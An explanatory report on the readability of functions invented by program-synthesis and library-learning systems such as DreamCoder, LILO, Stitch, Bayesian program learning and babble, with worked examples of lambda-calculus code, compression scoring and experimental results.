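# Readability of functions invented by program-synthesis and library-learning systems

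## Programs, libraries and what it means to read one

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs, usually from a few examples of what the program should do. Some synthesis systems also define new functions, store them in a library and use them to build later programs. Researchers disagree about how readable those functions are. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) presented one such system and called its layers of learned code "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) wrote that DreamCoder's libraries are "not necessarily interpretable" and that deciphering them takes expertise in the subject and knowledge of lambda calculus, the notation in which DreamCoder writes its code.

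DreamCoder and LILO share an author, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and LILO takes its overall design from DreamCoder. Both groups hope that people will find learned programs easier to understand than neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, whereas people have long practice in reading programs. The two groups disagree about how much of that advantage remains when a machine has written the program, and part of the disagreement is about what "reading" means.

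### A task small enough to do by hand

Ellis and colleagues illustrate their system with a task on lists of numbers. The system receives three pairs and must find a program that turns each list on the left into the one on the right:

- `[3 8]` → `[9 4]`
- `[7 2 3]` → `[4 3 8]`
- `[4 3 2]` → `[3 4 5]`

Most people will see fairly quickly that the rule is to reverse the list and add one to every number. The third pair alone would not determine the rule, since sorting the numbers in ascending order and adding one gives the same result. Even all three pairs do not strictly determine it because, as Grand and colleagues point out, a lookup table that stores the given answers also satisfies the examples, though it is useless for any other list.

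The system builds its programs from primitives, the basic functions its designers supply. Here `cons` puts an item at the front of a list, `nil` is the empty list, and `map` applies a function to every item. `fold` works through a list from its last item to its first and combines each item with the result so far. A set of primitives that suits one kind of task forms a domain-specific language. Designers must choose the set carefully, because some tasks become unsolvable if an essential primitive is missing, and the search for a program has too many combinations to try if the set is too large.

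Library learning takes part of that work off the designers. The system starts from the primitives and adds functions of its own, which the papers call abstractions and which are called invented functions here. The primitives and the invented functions together make up the library. In the list example, DreamCoder's library already holds two useful additions:

- `f1(x) = (+ x 1)`
- `f2(z) = (fold cons (cons z nil))`

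The operator comes first in this notation, so `(+ x 1)` means x + 1, and `f1` is easy enough to read. `f2` is harder. It starts with a list containing only `z` and puts the items of another list in front of it, one at a time, which adds `z` to the end of that other list. The other list doesn't appear in the definition because `fold` receives it later.

These two functions give a short solution, `(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))`. For the input `[7 2 3]`, `fold` starts with the empty list and appends 3, then 2, then 7, which gives `[3 2 7]`. Then `map f1` turns that into `[4 3 8]`.

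### Enough lambda notation to read the code

Lambda calculus lets you write a function without naming it. For example, `(λ (x) (+ x 1))` is the function that takes an input `x` and returns `x` plus one. Applied to 7, it gives 8. `f1` is only a label for this expression.

Many synthesis systems also drop the variable names and use de Bruijn indices instead. As *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) explains, `$0` stands for the input of the nearest enclosing λ, `$1` for the input of the next one out, and so on. The function above becomes `(λ (+ $0 1))`. This helps a system find repeated code, because `(λ (x) (+ x 1))` and `(λ (y) (+ y 1))` become the same text.

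People gain rather less. Replacing `f1` and `f2` by their definitions, a step called expansion, gives the list program in this form:

`(λ (map (λ (+ $0 1)) (fold (λ (fold cons (cons $0 nil))) nil $0)))`

`$0` occurs three times and means something different each time. The first is a number to be increased by one, the second is an item to be added to the end of a list, and the third is the whole input list.

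Functions that a system has invented for itself pose the same difficulty. Stitch, the tool that Bowers and colleagues built and that LILO uses to find new functions, produced this one from text-editing programs:

`(λ (λ (λ (flatten (map (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split empty_string $2))))))`

The function that Stitch labels `fn_43` takes a text, a replacement and a pattern, in that order. It splits the text into characters, swaps every character that matches the pattern for the replacement, and joins the pieces again. The `$2` near the end refers to the text, but the `$2` in the middle sits one λ deeper, so it refers to the replacement. Grand and colleagues understandably thought a reader would want help with this function.

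### Shorter programs count as more probable

Many programs fit any set of examples, so a synthesis system needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to choose the program with the smallest size, called its description length.

The same rule has a second form, in terms of probability. Grand and colleagues write the best program as the one that maximises

log p(task | program) + log p(program | library)

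The first term, p(task | program), records whether the program fits. For exact examples like the lists above, it is 1 if the program gets every pair right and 0 otherwise. The second term, p(program | library), is the program's prior probability, or how plausible it is before anyone looks at the examples. The system calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the program's parts. Each of these is below one, so a longer program is generally less probable. Taking −log₂ of the prior probability turns it back into a length in bits.

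A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. If a language offers ten symbols, all equally likely at every point, the expanded list program, which has 12 symbols without brackets and λs, has a prior probability of one in a trillion, or about 40 bits. Adding `f1` and `f2` to the language gives twelve symbols to choose from but shortens the program to six. Its probability rises to about one in three million, or 21.5 bits, although it still computes the same thing. A lookup table gets longer with every pair it stores, so it drops down the ranking as examples accumulate.

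An invented function can shorten programs, but its definition takes up space in the library. Bowers and colleagues work through three small arithmetic programs that contain, respectively, `(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))`, `(+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))` and `(+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))`. The best single function to extract is `fn0`, which multiplies its two inputs and adds three. By the rough count used above, the three programs shrink from 25 symbols to 19, while the definition of `fn0` adds five, for a net reduction of one symbol. With only two uses, adding `fn0` would have increased the total.

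It is hard to imagine when a person would want a word for "three plus a product". The arithmetic used to choose library functions measures how much code repeats and how often, not whether the repeated piece is also an idea that people have.

A shorter program is often easier to read. In a prominent example from the DreamCoder paper, a program that sorts a list makes five function calls when it can use the learned library and 32 when expanded into primitives. Ellis and colleagues call the expanded version "long and cryptic". Brevity clearly helps here, provided the reader already knows what the five calls do.

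### Four things a reader may want

Someone reading a learned program may want to follow each step, explain the program's purpose, predict its output on new inputs, or change it safely. Papers tend to use "interpretable" for any of these, though a reader can easily be able to do one and not another.

The most modest standard for reading a program is being able to follow its steps. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of methods that combine neural networks with program search, describes interpretation as reading the code step by step and understanding the primitives. By this standard the list program is readable, and so is `fn_43`, if the reader works through it patiently on paper. Almost any program with clear primitives meets this standard, which is a reason not to rely too much on it alone.

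A reader can trace `[7 2 3]` to `[4 3 8]` without noticing that `(fold f2 nil x)` reverses a list. To say what a program is for, the reader must recognize it as an instance of a concept they already have. Ellis and colleagues seem to mean this when they say that the sorting program reads naturally as "get the nth largest number", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Knowing the purpose does not guarantee correct predictions, though. Chaudhuri reproduces a short program, learned from recordings of laboratory mice, that decides whether two mice are engaged in a "sniff". It is 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a neural network. In Chaudhuri's English summary, the mice are sniffing if they are close together; otherwise, they are sniffing if their accelerations differ little.

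The code contains two formulas for distance. If zero is the cut-off in both, the first changes sign at about 12.8 and the second at about 8.5, in whatever units the data use. Above 12.8, the program's answer depends on the accelerations; below 8.5, it is "sniff"; and in between, it is "no sniff" whatever the accelerations are. The summary describes the program's purpose fairly, but a reader who relied on it would get some of the cases between 8.5 and 12.8 wrong.

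Changing a program safely requires knowledge of code outside it. Suppose someone wants the list program to add two instead of one. The obvious edit is to change the 1 inside `f1`, but `f1` belongs to the library, so the edit would alter every other program that calls it. Compression makes this problem worse because it favours functions with many callers. Moving code from one λ to another may also require renumbering its variables, and a mistake can leave a program that still runs but computes something else.

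### Structure and names

A program can be hard to read because of how it is divided up or because of what its parts are called. The computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan distinguished "structural interpretability" from "naming interpretability" during an online debate about whether symbolic models are easier to understand than neural networks, and added that others had noted the difference too. The comment appears in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Xuan, now at the National University of Singapore, did a PhD at MIT with Tenenbaum as one of two advisers, so this distinction also comes from someone close to the DreamCoder work.

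Structural readability is how closely a program's parts and their arrangement match the divisions a person would make. Naming readability is how accurately the names and descriptions convey what the parts do.

One of LILO's functions is a sensible abstraction that lacks only a descriptive name, which is easy to supply. Stitch found the expression `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))` in many text-editing solutions and stored it as `fn_42`. A person writing the same programs would probably have defined the same function and called it "vowel". By contrast, `fn0` could accurately be named `three_plus_product`, but the reader still wouldn't know why the function exists.

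Names can also mislead. `f2` only adds one item to the end of a list, but it is used in a program that reverses lists by having `fold` apply it repeatedly, so someone could easily name it "reverse" by mistake. A reader who trusted that name would misread every other program that uses `f2`, and might do better with no name at all.

Seen this way, the two papers contradict each other less than their wording suggests. Ellis and colleagues argue that each layer of the library is defined in terms of earlier layers, so a reader can always trace a function down to primitives. This is true by construction, but it guarantees only the first of the four goals. Grand and colleagues complain partly about names, and a label like `fn_43` supports their complaint. But they also say that a reader needs expertise in the subject, and better labels may not remove that need if the system has divided the subject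 in an unfamiliar way.

How often that happens depends a good deal on the parts a system starts with. Xuan's impression was that most applications of neural or Bayesian program synthesis have something like structural interpretability, even where the variable names are uninformative. This is a practitioner's unmeasured judgement about systems whose designers had usually chosen the building blocks with human concepts in mind.

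## Bayesian program learning with parts designed by people

Xuan gave two examples of learned programs whose structure a person can follow: a 2015 model of handwritten characters and a 2019 system for analysing time series. In both, people decided in advance what kinds of part a program could contain. The systems learned by choosing parts, arranging them and setting their numbers, but did not invent functions. They are therefore a useful baseline for judging systems that invent their own parts.

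Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) described the character model in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for drawing it. To train and test BPL, they created a dataset called Omniglot by asking people online to copy 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets with a mouse or trackpad, and saving both the pen movements and the finished images. BPL learned about drawing in general from 30 of the alphabets. They tested it on characters from the other 20, giving it only the images.

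### How a program draws a character

A new program comes from a series of random choices:

1. The number of strokes. A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the page until it lifts.
2. The number of sub-strokes in each stroke. Brief pauses of the pen separate one sub-stroke from the next.
3. A primitive for each sub-stroke, taken from a library of 1,250 simple movements. The choice depends on the previous primitive, so common combinations such as right angles come up often.
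4. The exact shape and size of each sub-stroke. Five control points fix a smooth curve.
5. The relation of each stroke to earlier ones. It can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of all of them.

A capital T, for instance, might have two strokes of one sub-stroke each, with the upright starting along the bar. As in library learning, the prior probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

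P(program) = P(k) × ∏ P(Sᵢ) P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

Here k is the number of strokes, Sᵢ is the i-th stroke and Rᵢ is its relation to the strokes before it. The probabilities come from how people draw. For example, half of all strokes begin along an earlier stroke, and 5% begin at the start of one.

The program adds noise each time it runs. It shifts the control points a little, varies the sizes, traces the pen's path, moves and rescales the whole figure, lays down ink, blurs it and flips some pixels. Two runs therefore give slightly different drawings of the same character.

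### From one image back to several programs

To recognize an image, BPL has to work backward to programs that could have produced it. It first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and turns them into a graph, with nodes at the ends and forks. A simulated pen then takes random walks over the graph until it has covered every line. The pen is more likely to go straight than to turn. BPL penalizes lifting the pen as much as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line as much as a 90-degree turn. This yields up to 150 candidates, which BPL scores and refines.

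What remains is a short list of programs, each with a weight:

wᵢ ∝ P(programᵢ, image)

The weighted list approximates the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each program given the image. A reader might learn from it that a character is probably two crossing strokes but possibly one stroke with a loop.

In practice the list is much less informative than that. Lake and colleagues show the five best programs for one character, with log-probabilities of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. If these are natural logarithms, the best program is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second, so nearly all the probability falls on one program. When BPL drew new examples of a character, it used its top program nearly every time, which the researchers attributed more to the model than to the search. They therefore replaced the weights with ones based only on rank. With ten programs, the best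 gets 34% and the second 17%, whatever the image looks like. The second-best program may still be worth reading, but its weight is a poor guide to how seriously to take it.

### Recognizing characters and fooling judges

In the classification test, people and models received one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. BPL refitted its five best programs to the other images and checked how well they matched. Lake and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of BPL and compared them with two neural networks.

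| Who or what did the test | Errors |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| BPL without learned preferences for shapes, sizes, positions and relations | 3.5% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network built for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| BPL with too much variation between drawings | 11.0% |
| Standard deep neural network for images | 13.5% |
| BPL restricted to a single continuous stroke | 14.0% |
| Guessing | 95% |

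The second row matters most for readability. This version of BPL did not favor any sub-stroke shape and treated all strokes as independent. It lost most of what a reader would regard as knowledge of handwriting, yet its error rate barely rose. Accurate recognition is therefore weak evidence that a program has divided a character sensibly.

BPL is also no longer the most accurate system. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) reports a neural network, trained on the same 30 alphabets, with an error rate of 2.5%. The network made no errors when its predictions were constrained to match every test image to a different candidate. It contains no explicit strokes. The reason to study BPL today is the form of its programs.

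A further experiment tested whether people could tell BPL's drawings from human ones. Nine people each drew a new example of a character after seeing one image of it, and BPL did the same nine times. Judges then saw the two sets of nine drawings and tried to pick BPL's, in 49 trials with feedback after every ten. They were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance (50%). Judges identified the single-stroke version more often, 65% of the time. But the version without learned preferences again did nearly as well as the full model, with judges identifying it 54% of the time.

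The difference showed up when judges watched films of a character being drawn. They identified BPL 59% of the time, and 71% when the researchers randomized the order and direction of its strokes. Unlike a finished drawing, a film shows a program's steps as well as its output. Without the learned preferences, for example, drawing a plus sign as two straight crossing strokes is no more probable in advance than drawing it in various odd ways. The results look the same on the page, but few people would call the odd ways a good explanation of a plus sign. Of all these tests, the films come closest to measuring structural readability, and BPL did well on them, though it didn't quite pass for a person.

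### Which parts a person can read

A BPL program consists of strokes, sub-strokes and four kinds of relation. These parts are meaningful to a reader because the designers took them from the physical act of writing. The boundaries between parts also follow human behaviour, since the training data record where people lifted the pen and where they paused. An algorithm that looks only for repeated code has no such information about where to divide a program.

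Lake and colleagues learned the primitives from recorded drawings, which they cut at the pauses into about 55,000 sub-strokes. They rescaled these to a common size, described each by its five control points, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 1,250 groups. Each primitive is an average curve, stored as ten coordinates, plus some numbers for how much the curve and its size may vary. It has an index such as 17 or 42 but no name. With only five alphabets to learn from, the same procedure gave 350 primitives.

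Still, a reader can plot primitive 17 to see what it is, which isn't possible with `fn_43`. The plot is about as useful as a name, at least for one primitive at a time. It is only a rough guide, though, because the index makes some shapes likely, while the control points chosen afterwards determine the actual curve.

BPL programs also leave out things that people notice. Lake and colleagues list parallel lines, symmetry, optional elements such as the bar through a 7, and connections between the end of one stroke and another stroke. Someone describing a capital H would probably mention that its uprights are parallel. The program has coordinates that happen to make them parallel, and the reader has to work that out from the numbers.

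An extended version of BPL comes closer to library learning by storing whole strokes and reusing them in other characters of the same alphabet. If a stored stroke accounts for m of the J choices made so far, the chance of using it again is m/(J + α). The chance of making a new stroke is α/(J + α), so a larger α makes new strokes more likely. The store grows with use, but it contains only strokes, so a reader always knows what kind of thing an entry is.

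*Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep* (Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum, 2020) introduced a training method that keeps the best programs found so far for each example, so that the search need not start afresh every time. One of the paper's models draws characters with a bank of 64 strokes that it learns from images alone. Another describes sets of text strings by regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text. Given "ecous", "indus", "midwous", "midwus" and "totus", it found `\l\l\l+us`, which means three or more lower-case letters followed by "us". An older training method, using the same notation on the same strings, found `\l\l\l\l\l+`, which means five or more lower-case letters. Both patterns are legible, but the second leaves out the "us" ending that all the strings share. A fixed language can ensure that people understand a program, but the search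 still has to find an informative one.

### Asking a program about a trend

In Xuan's other example, a computer can also do some of the reading. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019), Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wrote a small language for describing how a quantity changes over time. Its building blocks are kernels, which are formulas that take two moments and return a number for how closely the values at those moments vary together. A kernel for a yearly cycle, for instance, returns a high number for this July and last July.

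The language has five basic kernels: `LIN` for a straight-line trend, `PER` for a repeating pattern, `SE` for smooth variation, `C` for a constant and `WN` for random noise. Programs can add kernels, multiply them, or use `CP` to switch from one to another at a changepoint. To find programs that fit the data, the system repeatedly replaces a random piece of the current program with a random alternative, and keeps or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how the fit changes.

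For airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960, the researchers collected 60 programs in this way. They then estimated the probability of a feature by counting:

P(feature | data) ≈ (number of programs with the feature) / (number of programs)

`LIN` appeared in 95% of the programs, `PER` in 95% and a changepoint in 22%. The researchers repeated the exercise on four more real series and a flat line, and counted a feature as present if more than half the programs had it. The answers about trends, periods and changepoints were right in every case. Six series is a small test, and a person can check the answers for these by looking at the graphs. It is still a strong result for readability, because a few lines of code extracted a correct description from dozens of learned programs.

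Counting has its limits, because it ignores how the parts fit together. Adding `LIN` to `PER` gives a trend with a cycle on top. Multiplying them gives a cycle whose swings grow over time, with no trend underneath, yet the count reports a trend in both cases. One of the airline programs shows what else can get lost. In ordinary notation, and without its numbers, it is:

`(WN + C) × (PER + LIN + LIN) + WN`

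Saad and colleagues summarize the program as a linear and a periodic component plus white noise. But the first `WN` is part of a product, so the size of the noise depends on time. The two `LIN` kernels are centred on t = 1.2 and t = 4.9, so the noise is smallest halfway between them, near t = 3, and grows in both directions. The paper calls 8.6 the period of `PER`, but the formula squares a sine, so the pattern repeats every 4.3 units. Although people chose these names and wrote this summary, readers still need to check both against the code.

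The names still help. To make forecasts, the system translates each program into Venture, a general-purpose probabilistic programming language. The translation of the airline program describes the same model, but in nested, nameless functions of `x1` and `x2`, much like the list program after expansion.

Researchers still use kernel programs of this kind, for instance on astronomical data in *gallifrey* (2025) and on economic data in *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026). *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) drops the fixed set of kernels and lets coding agents write new ones, while a trusted interpreter ensures the results are mathematically valid. It argues that the programs are readable because they are short enough to analyse, but shortness is a weaker guarantee of readability than a language that labels every trend `LIN`.

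### Where the meaning came from

Lake and colleagues call BPL's causal representations "prewired". In a later review, *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), they write that some components are part of the architecture and others come from recorded drawings. For Saad and colleagues, who also built in structure, readability was partly a by-product of making the search work. They argue that general-purpose programming constructs leave too many programs to search through, and that a specialized language makes the problem manageable.

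The designers supplied the meaning of the parts, and learning chose and arranged them. This is good evidence that learning can leave a readable language readable, but much weaker evidence that it can produce one, since the only parts BPL learned, its primitives, are numbered curves. The designers also worked with subjects that people already understood well. Everyone knows what a pen stroke is, and statisticians were describing data in terms of trends and cycles long before anyone automated the job. Systems that invent their own functions have less of this help, as do the people who read those functions.

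## How wake-sleep systems invent functions

DreamCoder typically starts with a few primitives and 100 to 200 tasks, and invents a library of functions by repeating three phases. The wake phase searches for programs that solve tasks. Abstraction, a sleep phase, adds functions that make those programs shorter. Dreaming, the other sleep phase, trains a neural network to guide the next search. Only abstraction creates functions, but the other two phases determine which programs abstraction tries to shorten.

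### The cycle in three formulas

Ellis and colleagues describe the phases as three updates:

- Wake: ρₓ = argmax P[x | ρ] P[ρ | L], over programs ρ for which Q(ρ | x) is large
- Abstraction: L = argmax P[L] ∏ₓ max P[x | ρ] P[ρ | L], where the inner maximum is over refactorings ρ of ρₓ
- Dreaming: train Q(ρ | x) ≈ P[ρ | x, L], on tasks x taken from X or made up using L

X is the set of training tasks and x is one of them. ρ is a program, ρₓ is the best program found for task x, and L is the library. "Argmax" means the choice that maximizes the expression after it, and ∏ₓ multiplies over all tasks. As before, P[x | ρ] measures how well a program fits the examples, and P[ρ | L] is its prior probability. P[L] is the library's prior probability, which falls as the library's definitions get longer. Q(ρ | x) is the neural network's estimate, from the examples alone, of the probability that ρ is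 the right program for x.

In the wake phase the library stays fixed. DreamCoder goes through programs in order of their probability under Q, runs each one on the examples, and stops when its time is up. It keeps up to five solutions per task so that abstraction can use whichever one shares the most with solutions to other tasks, which may not be the one a person would find clearest.

In the abstraction phase the solutions stay fixed, apart from how they are written, and the library changes. Taking the negative logarithm of the second formula turns it into a sum to be minimised, namely the description length of the library plus the description lengths of the refactored programs. *Program-Synthesis-Driven Autodesign of Universal Unitary Operators* (2026), which uses DreamCoder to break matrices down into simpler ones, gives the cost of adding one function as:

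cost(f) + Σ cost(p′ᵢ)

Here f is the new function and p′ᵢ is the i-th program, rewritten to use it. DreamCoder adds the function that improves its score most, and repeats this until no addition improves the score.

### How `map` appears

In the examples so far, `map` was a primitive. Ellis and colleagues also show DreamCoder inventing it. One task is to double each element of a list, so that `[1 2 3]` becomes `[2 4 6]`. Another is to subtract one from each element, which gives `[0 1 2]`. The primitives include `car` (the first item of a list), `cdr` (the rest of the list) and `Y`, which lets a nameless function call itself. The wake phase finds these two programs, shown here with more descriptive variable names:

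`(Y (λ (self xs) (if (nil? xs) nil (cons (+ (car xs) (car xs)) (self (cdr xs))))))`

`(Y (λ (self xs) (if (nil? xs) nil (cons (- (car xs) 1) (self (cdr xs))))))`

Here `xs` is the list and `self` is the function itself. If the list is empty, the result is the empty list. Otherwise the program computes a new first item and puts it in front of whatever `self` returns for the rest of the list.

The programs differ only in the formula for the new item, so that formula is the natural part to make an input. But a caller could not supply it, because it contains `xs`, which has no meaning outside the function.

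DreamCoder gets around this by running part of the computation backward. Normally, applying a function means replacing its variable with the input, a step called β-reduction. For example, `((λ (z) (+ z z)) 5)` becomes `(+ 5 5)`. Two such steps in reverse are enough here:

1. `(+ (car xs) (car xs))` becomes `((λ (z) (+ z z)) (car xs))`. Doubling is now a function of its own that does not mention `xs`.
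2. The doubling function moves to the outside of the program, and a variable `f` takes its place.

The result is:

`((λ (f) (Y (λ (self xs) (if (nil? xs) nil (cons (f (car xs)) (self (cdr xs))))))) (λ (z) (+ z z)))`

The subtraction program can take the same form, except that it ends in `(λ (z) (- z 1))`. Everything before that last part is identical in the two programs, and DreamCoder stores it as a function, which programmers know as `map`. The solutions shrink to `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`.

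Not counting brackets, λs and the variable lists that follow the λs, the original programs have 14 and 13 symbols. Refactoring first lengthens each to 15. Once `map` is in the library, each program has four symbols and the definition has 12, so the total falls from 27 to 20.

The hard part is finding the right refactoring. Even with a limit on the number of backward steps, which Ellis and colleagues usually set at three, each of these programs can be rewritten in about 10¹⁴ ways. DreamCoder avoids listing them all by storing the choices that distinguish them. In `(+ 5 5)`, each 5 can either stay or become a variable whose value is 5. A single tree with two choice points covers all four resulting versions. Forty such independent choices would cover about a trillion programs. In the `map` example, a structure with about a million nodes represents all 10¹⁴ refactorings. DreamCoder builds it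 in minutes, whereas going through the programs one by one would take centuries.

For a reader, `map` is close to the best outcome, because programmers already know the concept and have a word for it. How often a system invents such familiar functions depends partly on how thoroughly it refactors. Ellis, Morales and colleagues presented DreamCoder's predecessor, EC², in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018). EC² could only extract fragments that were already visible in its programs. When Ellis and colleagues later compared the two systems on 20 introductory programming exercises, EC² built 14 rather specialized functions and failed on the harder tasks that combine two lists. DreamCoder solved all 20 with 11 functions, including `fold`, `map` and other standard tools of functional programming.

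### When a function is worth adding

The same way of counting gives a simple rule for when to add a function. Suppose a fragment of b symbols, with no inputs, occurs n times. Written out each time, it takes nb symbols. If the library defines it once, the definition takes b symbols and each use takes one, which makes b + n in total. The saving is therefore

nb − (b + n) = n(b − 1) − b

and the function is worth adding when n(b − 1) is greater than b. Any fragment of three or more symbols passes this test at its second use.

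A function with inputs saves less, because every call has to include them. If a function has k inputs and each appears once in its definition, the condition becomes n(b − k − 1) > b. An input that appears several times in the definition saves more, because each call includes it only once.

Applied to functions from earlier in this report, the rule gives:

| Function | Symbols in definition | Saved per use | Uses needed |
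|---|---|---|---|
| `fn_42`, the vowels | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| `fn_43`, replace matching characters | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| `fn0`, three plus a product | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| `f1`, add one | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Long fragments save more per use, so they need fewer uses to qualify, but they also tend to be harder to read. `fn_43` is hard to decipher and qualifies after two uses, while the easiest function to understand needs the most.

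DreamCoder's actual score is more complicated. It measures programs by their probability, so a call to a function that DreamCoder uses often carries a smaller penalty. It also multiplies the size of the definitions by an adjustable constant and adds a small fixed penalty for each function's usage weight. When DreamCoder measures a program's size, it counts a call to a library function as one unit, however much code the function expands to, which is one reason libraries become deep.

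None of these terms measures readability. The score doesn't reflect whether a function's inputs belong together, or whether a reader could guess what the function does from seeing it used. When an invented function is readable, it is because the short code also happened to be clear.

Compression and human preference coincide to some extent. For *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), four of its authors compared pairs of refactorings for 19 programming problems without knowing how each had scored. Description length agreed with their preferences better than the other measures tested, and token count also did reasonably well. This is modest evidence, because the judges were few and had worked on the project, and the comparison measured preference rather than understanding. People may also choose functions with future tasks in mind. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction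 Learning* (2026) tests this possibility against DreamCoder's approach of compressing past solutions.

### What dreaming contributes

A hundred or so tasks are too few to train a neural network well, so DreamCoder generates more. It assembles random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from the training tasks. Each program's inputs and outputs define a new task. These tasks, called fantasies, make up half of the training data. The other half are replays, real tasks that DreamCoder has already solved.

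For each fantasy, DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves the task and trains the network to predict that program, rather than the random one that generated the task. This teaches the network to favor one form among equivalent programs. In a test with only 0, 1 and addition, a network trained this way grouped its additions to the right in 98% of cases and added zero in 2.5%. A network trained to match the whole range of equivalent programs did so in 56% and 32% of cases, and produced expressions like `(+ (+ (+ 0 0) (+ 0 1)) 1)`.

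Ellis and colleagues wanted this uniformity because it speeds up search. It probably also helps readers, who don't have to work out whether two differently written expressions mean the same thing. It should also make shared fragments easier to find.

After dreaming, the cycle starts again with a larger library and a better-trained network. Functions from one round can become parts of the next round's functions. On list tasks, for example, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, and then used that to find the nth largest.

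### The results in 2018–2021

EC² solved 94% of the list tasks held out for testing. The starting primitives alone were enough to solve only 3.7% of the text-editing test problems, while EC² solved 74% and DreamCoder 79.6%. With the larger computing budget of a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, slightly more than the winner's 82.4%.

DreamCoder also learned to draw figures with a simulated pen and to plan towers of toy blocks. In both domains it solved nearly all the test tasks, while versions without abstraction or without dreaming never solved more than 60%. Given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it found formulas for 93% of them in the best of five runs and 84% on average. The 20 programming exercises took about five days on 64 processors.

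These scores measure solved tasks, so a good score doesn't guarantee a readable library. The drawing library contained easily recognized functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and others that the researchers labelled "s-curve" and "arc". In the 2021 version of the DreamCoder paper, Ellis and colleagues concede that the last two "may be less interpretable", although the system found them useful for many drawings.

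EC² provides an example from algebra. One of its functions, `f4`, computes polynomials of degree four. When expanded, it has the form

r₁ + x(r₂ + x(r₃x(x + r₄) + r₅))

where the r's are adjustable numbers. It has five of them, the same number as the usual sum of powers of x. Anyone who multiplies it out can confirm that it is a fourth-degree polynomial, but the coefficients they learned to look for at school aren't there to be read off.

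### Stitch: building the function from the top down

DreamCoder's refactoring becomes impractical for long programs. Stitch, by Bowers and colleagues, skips most of the refactoring and constructs candidate functions directly, checking them against the existing programs as it builds them.

On the three arithmetic programs from earlier, Stitch starts with a single hole, written `??`, which matches any piece of code, and fills it in bit by bit. The partial function `(+ 3 ??)` matches four expressions. Three have seven symbols each, and the fourth, `(+ 3 x)`, has three. A function can't save more code than it replaces, so no function built from `(+ 3 ??)` can save more than 7 + 7 + 7 + 3 = 24 symbols. Filling in more detail never adds matches. `(+ 3 (* ?? ??))` matches only the three seven-symbol expressions, which lowers the limit to 21.

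If Stitch has already found a complete function that saves more than the limit for some branch of the search, it can skip that branch. This method, called branch and bound, skips most of the possibilities but still finds the single function with the best score, apart from a rare exception caused by one of its shortcuts. Stitch then rewrites all the programs with that function and starts over to find the next.

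As one of its shortcuts, Stitch writes an input's value into the definition if that value would be the same in every call. This is why `fn0` means "three plus a product". Most people would find the more general function "add a number to a product" more familiar, but Stitch discards it because the number is 3 in all three programs. The shortcut makes calls shorter, but it can make a coincidence in the examples part of a function's meaning.

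Stitch typically finds a function in tens of milliseconds, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder. Bowers and colleagues also ran it on eight collections of 250 drawing and building programs, with average program lengths between 76 and 189 symbols. DreamCoder found no functions in these collections, even with hours of computing time and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took at most 77 seconds, and its functions made unseen programs 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. Bowers and colleagues describe the "quality" of Stitch's libraries as comparable to or better than that of DreamCoder's, but they measure quality by compression.

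Stitch gains speed by skipping refactoring, but as a result it cannot turn the formula in the doubling program into an input, because the formula depends on a variable inside the function. On programs from DreamCoder's programming exercises, a basic prototype of Stitch found three of five standard functions: `fold`, `map` and `zip_with`, which combines two lists item by item. It missed `filter` and `unfold`. After the researchers added one backward step of refactoring and DreamCoder's probability score, the prototype found all five in 51 minutes. DreamCoder needed four backward steps and more than two and a half days. A purely textual search is therefore likely to miss some functions that programmers would recognize at once.

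### babble: matching code that means the same

DreamCoder and Stitch can both miss what two pieces of code have in common if they are written differently. A person can see that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to something, but a tool that compares only the text must be given the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter.

*babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2023) lets users supply such facts in the form of equations. It applies the equations to the programs and stores all the resulting versions in an equivalence graph, or e-graph, which groups expressions that mean the same thing. The e-graph resembles DreamCoder's tree of choices, but the equations can express knowledge about the subject, such as that scaling a figure by 1 leaves it unchanged.

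babble then looks for shared patterns by anti-unification, which means finding the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. Take a hexagon at its original size and an octagon at twice its original size:

`scale(repRot(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)`

`scale(repRot(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)`

`repRot` draws copies of a side, turning by a fixed angle each time. babble compares the expressions from the outside in, keeps what is the same and puts a variable wherever they differ. The pair 6 and 8 comes up three times and gets the same variable, X, each time. The pair 1 and 2 gets another variable, Y. The result is

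`scale(repRot(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)`

or, in words, a regular polygon with X sides, scaled by Y.

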